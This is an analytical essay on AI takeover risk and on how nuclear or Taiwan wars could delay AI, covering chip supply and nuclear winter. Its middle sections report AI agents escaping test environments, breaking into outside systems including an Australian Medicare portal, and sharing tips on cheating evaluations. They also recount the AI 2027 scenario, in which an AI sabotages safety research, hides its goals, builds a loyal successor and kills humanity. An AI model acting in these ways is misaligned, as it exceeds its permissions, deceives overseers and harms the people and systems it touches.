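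In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy through shares or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. Wages are not a reliable warning, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues they rise while automation is partial, then collapse before it is complete.

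Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. The argument about culture is that AI systems that write, recommend and converse could keep such a belief circulating without needing human minds, and could find its most persuasive version much faster than people can learn to resist it.

States have similarly depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need pushed governments to provide schools and extend political rights, and they cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where investment in education and the rule of law helped bring about democracy. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

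The three problems also reinforce one another. For example, voters might demand a tax on AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. But by then the companies would have more money for lobbying and more influence over public opinion, and the government would depend on their success.

Oil states provide a partial test of the argument about taxes. Many governments that live mainly on oil are undemocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it still is one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a large source of income that doesn't come from citizens' work, at least while the state still needs those citizens to staff its hospitals, offices and army. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that no longer needs its citizens even for those jobs, and no such state has ever existed.

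Their argument requires AI to become better or cheaper than people at almost all cognitive work, and governments to fail to correct the trend over many years. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans lose influence. A major war could interrupt that progress. Gradual disempowerment is probably the slowest way AI might gain power, so it leaves the most time for war to come first. It is also the hardest to put a date on, since no single event would mark its completion.

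### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

A takeover, unlike a handover or gradual disempowerment, would require AI systems to act against the people in charge of them. OpenAI's agents did this several times on a small scale in 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, describes agents that escaped their test environments and broke into systems at companies including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal, which rents out computing power. No agent left OpenAI's own network, so none seems to have copied itself elsewhere.

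Fortune (2026) reported another case in September, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to share tips on cheating in the company's evaluations. This kind of behaviour worries Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises his concern that a model rewarded in training for scoring well may learn to game the grading instead of helping people.

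OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework later that month (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October it had disclosed 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical, but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

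The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. On 19 June, OpenAI staff were using an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

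The direct effect was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted anything or kept a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal holds non-sensitive information. However, Australian investigations were still under way when the article appeared in September.

The delays are more worrying than the damage. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. An agent trying to keep its access would have had nearly two months to use it. The company told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, by emailing a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

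These incidents are better evidence of weak oversight than of an AI bid for power. The Medicare agent seems to have been trying to finish its research task, and there is no sign that it tried to gain lasting control of anything. Nineteen cases are also very few among billions of runs, though the reviewers may have missed others. The incidents show that agents can already break into outside systems without being told to. A takeover would also require agents to keep control of those systems while people tried to remove them, and the incidents do not show whether they could.

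Incidents like the Medicare breach may also slow the handover of power to AI. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for the AI safety legislation that Australia plans to introduce in 2027.

### The takeover in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, gave the most detailed published account of how a takeover might happen, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. They wrote two endings and thought the one in which the race continues was more likely. It goes roughly as follows:

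1. During 2027, AI automates first coding and then the rest of AI research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company. China steals OpenBrain's model and is soon only a few months behind.
2. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging research into making AI safe. A committee of company and government officials decides to carry on, because it fears losing to China.
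3. Agent-4 builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than the company's.
4. The company and then the government rely on AI for more and more decisions. Around the end of 2027, humans pass the point of no return.
5. In 2028 and 2029, AI directs people to build robots, and the robots build factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to run a shared AI, unaware that neither country's AI is on their side.
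6. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs human labour, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

Agent-4 never escapes from OpenBrain, although many stories about dangerous AI centre on escape. Lifland explains in the AXRP interview that the leading companies own most of the chips that run advanced AI. A system that fled would have far less computing power than the AI systems that stayed behind, and they would soon overtake it. It might also get caught and unite people against it. By staying, a system keeps access to the company's computers and eventually gains the trust of the company's managers and the government.

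The AI then waits more than two years before it kills anyone. By that stage people have almost no chance of taking back control, so it gains very little by hurrying. It first needs robots, power plants and chip factories that can keep it running without people. Lifland admits that the team did not think hard about the exact length of the wait. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%, because keeping humans alive would take few of its resources.

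In this story, AI gains irreversible control in 2027, while daily life still seems fairly normal, and most people would not know that it had happened. The important date for judging which danger comes first is therefore 2027, not 2030.

The story depends on many things going wrong together. AI must develop goals that conflict with its developers' intentions, hide them, and pass them on to a more capable successor. That last step may be hard, because human researchers struggle with it, but Lifland roughly estimates that Agent-4 devotes at least a thousand times as much effort to the problem as they do. The people in charge must also ignore clear warnings. Lifland accepts that most of the details are unlikely, as they are in any scenario this specific, so rejecting one of them does not rule out a takeover by another path.

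Progress could also be slower than in the scenario, where AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Before his group's November update, Lifland's median estimate for that step was two years, and he gave it a one in five chance of taking more than about ten. A longer transition would give governments more chances to notice a problem and act. A takeover would also be harder in some ways if several companies were equally advanced, since each could use its AI to watch for rogue systems elsewhere. That protection would disappear if all the companies' systems were misaligned and able to cooperate.

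### Electricity, chips and repair

Every AI system today depends on human industry. People run the power stations and maintain the grid that keep data centres supplied with electricity, and technicians replace chips when they wear out. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, mainly in Taiwan. These factories rely on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. An AI that lost all this human labour would stop working, probably within days of the power failing.

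Robots would have to do this work before AI could manage without people, and they are improving. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra had completed tasks with a simulated humanoid in 61 of 100 attempts.

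Both results are impressive, but packing parts in a factory is much easier than repairing a failed transformer in a storm. Errors also add up over long jobs. A robot that completed each step correctly 96% of the time would finish a fifty-step repair without a mistake only 13% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem because robots can often retry a failed step, though not when the mistake destroys the part.

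The number of robots matters as much as their skill. If robot-run industry starts at a thousandth of the size it needs to support itself, it must double about ten times. That would take ten years if it doubled every year, but only two and a half if it doubled every three months. *AI 2027* assumes growth nearer the fast end, but nobody has yet seen robots build robots at close to that speed.

AI could gain power over the world years before robots could replace the people it depends on. Every human government depends on electricians and farmers, yet still governs them. An AI in control of money, communications and weapons could pay or threaten people to keep its data centres running. It would need to be self-sufficient only to survive without humans.

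This dependence gives an AI that seeks power a strong reason to avoid a ruinous war. A nuclear exchange would destroy power grids, ports and chip factories and kill the workers who know how to run them, so it could end the AI along with industrial civilisation. A biological weapon leaves buildings and machines intact, which is presumably part of why the AI in *AI 2027* uses one, though only after it has built its own industry. Lifland also mentions a scenario in which an AI releases a disease earlier and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it, because it still needs their labour.

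An AI's incentive to avoid war has limits. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down might accept a high risk of war, since it would have little to lose. An AI might also threaten war without wanting one, or misjudge how a government would react. Many harmful systems would not plan far enough ahead to care about the power grid. Above all, humans can start a war whatever an AI prefers, possibly because they fear what a rival's AI is about to do. Self-interest therefore makes an AI less likely to cause collapse deliberately, but it protects much less against wars that people might start.

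### Christiano and the sceptics on the length of the delay

In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", a much shorter timescale than most researchers had previously estimated. Christiano helped to invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, has worked on AI safety for the US government, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke as a private citizen. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the important decisions, and even the US president could do nothing effective to stop them.

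If AI development continues as fast as possible, Christiano considers a takeover in that period "something like a coin flip", equivalent to a constant risk of about 21% a year. He hopes the true risk is lower because governments will intervene. In an interview a week later, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace.

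These numbers imply a very short delay between capability and power. If a takeover requires superintelligence and has a more than 10% chance of happening within a year at full speed, then it must follow within the same year in more than three in ten of the cases where superintelligence arrives. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises how Christiano thinks this could happen. A large group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over the computers on which the internet depends, then overthrow the US government. This takeover would be faster than the one in *AI 2027* and would not depend on robots being built first.

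*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, and partly because METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models much faster than before. Both are good evidence that AI capabilities are advancing quickly, but weaker evidence about a takeover, because proving theorems doesn't require a system to keep control of anything while people fight back. The AI Futures Project relied on the same METR finding when it moved its forecast dates earlier, so its agreement with Christiano adds less support than it seems to.

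Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, calls AI takeover stories science fiction that helps AI companies recruit staff, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Recruitment may explain why some companies like to tell these stories, but it seems an unlikely motive for Christiano, who wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

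Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a more serious reason to expect a long delay. They agree that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and hospitals found faster ways to test them.

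This argument is strong for power that institutions hand over and for gradual disempowerment, because both depend on the decisions of thousands of organisations. It is less convincing for a takeover that begins inside an AI company, because the company adopts its own systems before anyone else does, and an AI that breaks into a computer does not need the owner's approval. The Medicare agent got into a government server although nobody in Australia had decided to use it. Gaining lasting power would take longer than breaking in, however, because an AI would still need the cooperation of people who could cut off its electricity.

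Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as close to superintelligence as the mathematical results suggest. They see a growing gap between its performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Taking over a country is about as open-ended as a task can be, and an AI could not practise it safely beforehand. Christiano replies that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could learn from experience well enough to leave humans with very little chance of competing.

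Christiano's case for a takeover within a year needs both very rapid progress and an AI that can turn intelligence into lasting control almost at once. Decent evidence supports rapid progress, but hardly any suggests that an AI could keep control. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, considers it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, which seems about right. The case for a long delay is much weaker over a decade, because organisations will have had time to adopt AI and agents may have become far better at open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers begin to accept the resulting papers, one of the best reasons for doubting Christiano's dates will be gone.

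## What a war would do to civilisation and to AI development

War could delay AI by wrecking industrial civilisation or by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, which a much smaller war could do. A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would probably set AI back by decades. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, might delay AI by between a few months and about four years. Some wars could speed AI up by prompting governments to spend more on it and drop restrictions.

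### From warheads to famine

Blast, heat and radiation would kill people within days or weeks, but after a large nuclear war famine might kill many more. The theory of nuclear winter links the bombs to the famine in five steps:

1. Warheads explode over cities. The flash of heat sets fire to buildings kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires among the rubble.
2. In some places the fires merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose rising air pulls in strong winds from every side. Hiroshima had one and Nagasaki did not.
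3. The column of hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes out soot that stays below about 12 km, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can remain for years. Sunlight warms it and lifts it higher still.
4. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, so the surface cools and less rain falls.
5. Harvests fail, countries stop exporting food, and people starve when their stocks run out.

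Part of the third step has happened on a small scale. After huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it circled the world for months.

A group of climate scientists centred on Rutgers University has done the most work on this theory. In 2022 they combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how six hypothetical nuclear wars would affect the world's food supply. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan. The sixth is between the United States and its allies on one side and Russia on the other, and includes attacks on China.

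| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
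| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

A 15-kiloton weapon is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The smallest war cools the world's farmland by 1 to 2°C and cuts the calories from major crops by 7% for about five years. World harvests have not fallen that far below normal in any year since records began in 1961. The largest war cools farmland by 12 to 16°C and cuts the calories from crops by about 90% by the third or fourth year.

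The figures for hunger depend on politics almost as much as on climate. The Rutgers group assumed that countries would stop trading food and would eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. It left out most of the ways farmers might adapt, such as switching to hardier crops or building greenhouses. If countries instead shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the grain now used as feed, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the case for which the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. Perfect sharing is unlikely in such a famine, but rationing and some continued trade could save hundreds of millions of lives.

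The soot's other effects are small by comparison. For example, it would damage the ozone layer, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the extra ultraviolet light after the smallest of these wars would cause up to 75,000 deaths from skin cancer over a century.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, think much less soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each use fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed low enough for rain to remove it. The remaining soot affected temperatures for no more than five years, mostly in the far north, and none of the simulations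 produced a nuclear winter.

The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model starting with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere, and got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. The two groups therefore mostly agree about the effects of high-altitude soot, but disagree about fires and smoke plumes.

Alan Robock of Rutgers and his colleagues replied that the simulation had too little fuel and too strong a wind, stopped too soon, and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the rising smoke. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (Reisner, Koo and colleagues, 2019), the Los Alamos team reported new runs with more fuel and defended the wind speed and the short duration. The team admitted that its fires had not become firestorms, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete. It agreed that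 the effect of condensation needed more research.

In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated that a plume of dry air would have to start at least 60°C hotter than the surrounding air to reach the stratosphere. Their simulated dry plumes were far cooler than that, but moist plumes could reach it, even in air of ordinary humidity. Because the Los Alamos simulations used dry air, they are poor evidence that soot from a real firestorm would stay low, though they are better evidence that some cities would not have a firestorm at all.

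The effect on the climate also depends on how much fuel burns. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the same 100-bomb war. When the fires burned 10 kg of material per square metre, the soot soon washed out and had no effect on the world's average climate. When they burned 160 kg per square metre and 100 of them burned at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. Experience suggests that about 40 kg per square metre is enough for a firestorm if the fire is large and the wind is light.

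The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a more recent simulation, whose results fall between the extremes. In it, a small nuclear war on the Ukraine-Russia border cooled the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C on average in the first year, and Russia by about 5°C. The climate disruption lasted roughly six years.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies usually predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories usually doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgement. It may, but the Livermore study, which came from a weapons laboratory, found cooling when the fires were large enough, so affiliation does not fully explain the disagreement.

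The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), requested by Congress, did not settle the argument. The committee reviewed existing research without running its own models, and did not link particular wars to particular outcomes. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn, what the fires emit, and how societies respond. It also warned that uncertainty builds up from one step of the analysis to the next. If each of six steps could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the final answer could typically be wrong by a factor of more than five. A United Nations panel will publish its own study in 2027.

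However, the committee's work gives reasons to doubt the worst case. The committee thought a country would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and it suggested 2,000 warheads as a plausible figure for a large war. The Rutgers group's largest war uses 4,400, more than all the nuclear-armed states combined now have deployed. Scaling that war's 150 million tonnes of soot down to 2,000 warheads gives 68 million tonnes, or 34 million if only half of the warheads hit cities. These rough estimates may be too low, because the first warheads would probably hit the most flammable targets. But even about 34 million tonnes would leave close to 2 billion people without food if trade stopped, according to the Rutgers group's figures.

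It seems reasonable to expect that a small war would cause less cooling than the Rutgers group predicts, and that a large one would cause a severe food crisis. The weapons laboratories simulated only 100 small bombs. A large war would involve far more strategic warheads, which are several times to several dozen times as powerful and would each set a much larger area alight at once.

### Whether civilisation would recover

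Even the worst of these wars would probably leave more than a billion people alive, and extinction looks very unlikely. An analyst who works with a charity that studies food supply after disasters estimated the risk of extinction by multiplying a 1.3% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.2% chance that the world then cannot grow enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that this shortage kills everyone. The result is about 1 in 2 billion a year. He then averaged it with a far lower figure based on deaths in past wars and got about 6 in a trillion.

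The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part. He based it on how long a typical mammal species lasts, about a million years, which has little to do with how people would cope with a nuclear winter. A climate scientist who worked on the Rutgers models guessed that 150 million tonnes of soot would carry an extinction risk of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. The higher guess raises the annual risk to about 1 in 18 million, which is still tiny. The first two numbers are more useful here. Together they give a 0.055% chance per year of a war that leaves the world short of food, close to the superforecasters' figure for a war that kills a tenth of humanity.

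Some countries would do much better than others. In the Rutgers simulations, Australia's harvest in the second year is above normal even after the largest war, mainly because its wheat tolerates the cold. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a study of city farming in New Zealand, assumes crop yields of about 92% of normal with 5 million tonnes of soot and 39% with 150 million. New Zealand exports most of the food it produces, so even 39% of normal yields might feed its people.

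*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on how regions would cope with global catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of electricity grids. Australia seemed resilient to the widest range of catastrophes, though no country was clearly the best placed for all of them. Isolation, home-grown food, good government and low inequality all helped. Evidence from a run of cold years in the sixth century supports the point about government, since societies in which more people took part in politics tended to cope better. But the review partly counted how often researchers had named each country as resilient, so its results may also reflect which countries they chose to study.

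Survivors could also draw on libraries and hard drives in the Southern Hemisphere, which hold most of what anyone would need to know about antibiotics, steelmaking or electric motors. They could salvage metal from the cities instead of mining it. West Germany and Japan were both producing more in the 1950s than before the Second World War, although bombing had destroyed much of their industry.

That precedent is less encouraging than it seems, because both countries had help from an undamaged United States and could buy what they lacked on world markets. After a nuclear war, Australia would have no such partner. It imports most of its fuel, and its farms need fertiliser and spare parts from abroad. Jehn and colleagues conclude that even Australia would depend on continued trade and international cooperation.

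Written knowledge also leaves out a lot of what skilled workers know. In the 2000s, American engineers spent years relearning how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because few records had survived and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s were gone. They had the resources of a rich country and needed only one material, whereas an advanced chip factory uses thousands of materials and machines.

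The analyst who made the extinction estimate also doubts that nuclear war would cause a worldwide collapse. He cites a study that found that the largest possible first strike, which would be Russia's, could destroy about 65,000 square kilometres, or 3.4% of the world's urban area. But area is a poor measure of importance, because a few hundred warheads could destroy most of the major ports, refineries and power stations in several large economies. Weapons exploded high above the atmosphere could also produce electromagnetic pulses that disable electricity grids across a continent, and replacing the largest transformers normally takes years.

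A permanent end to civilisation is therefore unlikely. But a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would probably cause at least a temporary collapse, even if nuclear winter were mild, because so much of the world's advanced technology depends on the countries that would be fighting.

### The supply of advanced chips

AI depends on an unusually fragile part of modern industry. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia and AMD. It makes far from all the world's chips (News Made Clear, *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips*, 2026), and many countries make the simpler ones that go into cars and washing machines. But in 2019 Taiwan had about nine-tenths of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. Its share has presumably fallen since TSMC began production in the United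 States, but most AI chips almost certainly still come from Taiwan.

TSMC is moving some production to Arizona. *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion* (Deng, 2026) reported in July that the company would invest another $100 billion there, on top of the $165 billion it had already promised. The plan is now for 12 factories and a research centre, according to *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026). *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026) lists ten factories and two advanced packaging plants, which may be the same 12 buildings. In early December the company broke ground on its next Arizona factory, and the head of AMD attended (AMD, 2026).

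Most of this capacity does not exist yet. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and took nearly four years to reach mass production. At that pace, the factory begun this month would open in about 2030. The company may build faster with experience, but in many forecasts AI takes over AI research before then, so the new factories might open too late to protect AI development when it matters most.

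Even so, the existing Arizona plant could matter in an emergency. It now supplies Apple with about 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). A phone processor takes up roughly 100 square millimetres of silicon, and a recent Nvidia AI chip about 1,600. If all of Apple's chips were the size of a phone processor, the same silicon would make about 6 million AI chips. The real number would be lower because big chips are more often faulty and some of Apple's chips are smaller than a phone processor. It would still be a substantial supply if the American government prioritised AI chips over phone chips.

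Silicon is only one of several bottlenecks, though. An AI chip needs advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Hart reports that Nvidia alone uses about 60% of TSMC's capacity for its main packaging method. When the Arizona factory produced its first AI chips in late 2025, TSMC still had to package them in Taiwan. Three companies make nearly all of this fast memory, and two of them are South Korean. Chip factories also need ASML's lithography machines, whose mirrors come only from Zeiss in Germany.

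China has its own chipmakers, but the largest, SMIC, is one or two generations behind TSMC, according to Hart. A war over Taiwan would therefore hurt Chinese AI companies less than American ones, relative to where each started, but it would not give China a supply of the best chips.

### What would survive

AI could keep running if chip production stopped tomorrow, because millions of chips are already in data centres and most would go on working for years. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. The United States, thousands of kilometres from Taiwan, has more of these chips than any other country.

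AI models are even harder to destroy. The weights of a large model fit on a few hard drives, and people all over the world have downloaded the best Chinese open models. One rack of modern chips can run such a model on about as much electricity as a few houses draw at peak use, so a town with solar panels could power one. After a collapse, a model like that might be a very good engineering adviser, but it could not make new chips or stop the old ones from wearing out.

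Developing more powerful AI takes far more equipment. The largest training runs need a single site, or several closely connected ones, with as much power as a large city. Northern Virginia has the world's biggest concentration of data centres, and it is next to Washington, which would be one of the first targets in a nuclear war. Most researchers at the leading American AI companies work in and around San Francisco. A few warheads could therefore destroy much of the expertise and many of the machines.

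### Three wars compared

A war over Taiwan is the most likely way for conflict to interrupt AI development. A tight Chinese blockade could force Taiwan's chipmakers to cut production within weeks, even if no factories were bombed. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and normally keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity. An invasion would probably stop chip production altogether. TSMC's chairman said in 2022 that the company's factories could not operate after an invasion, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States.

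*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues that even if an invasion of Taiwan did not lead to a wider war, the sanctions that followed would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. This is plausible, but governments often leave gaps in sanctions for things they badly need. European countries kept buying Russian gas after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the United States might want Taiwanese chips even more.

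Suppose a war completely stopped the supply of new AI chips for three years and that, as in Cotra's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute half of normal progress. If algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, AI would make a year and a half's worth of normal progress in those three years, so the delay would be a year and a half. In practice, a shortage of computing power for experiments would make the delay longer, though probably not much longer than three years. Chip production in Arizona and South Korea would shorten it.

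A shortage of money could slow AI development as much as a shortage of chips. A war over Taiwan would damage the whole electronics industry and might end the investment boom that pays for AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* estimates that a severe depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI beyond 2043. That figure is from 2023, when AGI seemed further off, and looks too high now. But a crash could easily add a year or two to the delay.

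A war over Taiwan would slow AI development most if advanced AI was still far off when the war began. If the war started in 2028 and AI could already do most AI research by then, companies might have enough chips to continue without new ones. If AI still needed another ten years of growth in computing power, losing Taiwan's chip production would set it back much more.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would affect AI mostly through food and trade, since neither country makes advanced chips. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are central to the chip industry, each import more than half of their calories, so they would be vulnerable to a collapse in food exports. In a moderate shortage, they are rich enough to outbid poorer countries, and most of the deaths would be elsewhere. If the war produced 5 million tonnes of soot or less, chip production would probably recover within months.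 With 47 million tonnes, crops would yield about half of their normal calories. Even rich countries might then be unable to buy enough food, and governments would have more urgent uses for electricity and labour than training AI.

The largest war the Rutgers group modelled is a full exchange between the United States and Russia, with strikes also on China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. It includes no strikes on Taiwan or the Netherlands, so the TSMC and ASML factories there might survive. But they would be of little use without German mirrors, Japanese chemicals, American equipment and customers who could pay.

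Survivors would then have to rebuild most of the supply chain. The first microprocessor came out in 1971, about fifty years before the chips that trained GPT-4. Survivors with textbooks and working examples could go faster, but they would have far fewer engineers and no mass market to pay for factories that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Twenty years seems optimistic, and rebuilding could easily take several generations.

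| War | Likely delay to AI | Would advanced industry collapse in most of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan lasting less than a year | A few months to a year | Very unlikely |
| Invasion that closes Taiwan's chip factories | One to four years | Unlikely unless it becomes nuclear |
| India and Pakistan, up to 5 million tonnes of soot | A few months to two years | Very unlikely |
| India and Pakistan, 47 million tonnes of soot | Five to fifteen years | Possible |
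| Full exchange between the United States and Russia | Twenty years to several generations | Probable |

All the delays in the table are judgements. The soot and famine figures come from published models and the facts about Arizona come from news reports, but there is no established way to turn them into years of delay. The estimate for an invasion of Taiwan is the most reliable, because the time needed to build a chip factory is well known. The estimate for a full nuclear exchange is the least reliable, and could be wrong by a factor of three or more.

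### How war could speed AI up

War has often accelerated technology. The United States set up the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested an atomic bomb in 1945. Its factories built about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944. A government that believed AI would decide a war might try to speed up AI development in a similar way.

A war would have less room to speed up AI development than the Second World War had to speed up the development of nuclear weapons. Almost nobody was spending money on nuclear weapons before that war, so government funding made an enormous difference. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and many of the limits they face are physical. In the 1940s, car factories could switch to making aircraft, but no other kind of factory can switch to making advanced chips. A new chip factory started during a war would probably not open until the war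 was over.

A government could do more, at least in the short term, by redirecting what already exists. It could order chip factories to put AI ahead of phones, give data centres priority for electricity, and waive the permits that slow down new power stations. It could also merge rival companies' projects. If three companies with equal numbers of chips combined them for a single training run, they would have three times the computing power of one company. A company whose stock of chips doubles every year would take more than a year and a half to reach that level alone. The companies would have to stop serving most of their customers, and their researchers might not work well together, but the merger could be done in months.

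Whether a war speeds up or slows down AI development depends largely on whether it disrupts the supply of chips. A long conventional war in Europe or the Middle East, or just the fear of one with China, could bring in government money while leaving the supply chain intact. A war over Taiwan would bring in government money but also disrupt the chip supply. Mobilisation might make up for some of the lost chips in the first year, but probably not for three years without new ones. A large nuclear war would leave very little to mobilise.

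War might speed up the growth of AI's power more than the growth of its capability. Governments at war often suspend the laws and professional standards that slow the handover of decisions to AI, and they accept risks they would otherwise refuse. In Ukraine, radio jamming has pushed both sides to use drones that can follow a target on their own for the last part of their flight. A government could also let AI run supply lines, factories or cyber defences because human officials were too slow, even if the AI was no more capable than the year before.

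Such changes can easily outlast the emergency. To pay for the war, the United States began requiring employers in 1943 to deduct income tax from wages, and it still requires this. If an AI system had run a country's electricity grid or military supplies throughout a war, officials might find it just as hard to give up.

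## Why states might go to war over advanced AI

Progress in AI could itself cause a war. A government that expects AI to make a rival far stronger has a reason to fight before that happens. Such a war would probably come in the last years before AI gained real power. Political scientists developed a theory of this kind of war long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The commitment problem

War destroys lives and wealth, so if two governments could foresee its result, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why they sometimes fail to. One reason is that each side has secrets about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem. No court or police force can make a state keep its promises, so a bargain may fail if one side will later have the power and the motive to break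 it.

A preventive war can start because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Even if it would like to make that promise and its rival would like to believe it, both know that it will demand more once it can. According to Fearon, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear an invasion. The two sides can go to war even when they agree completely about each other's strength and intentions.

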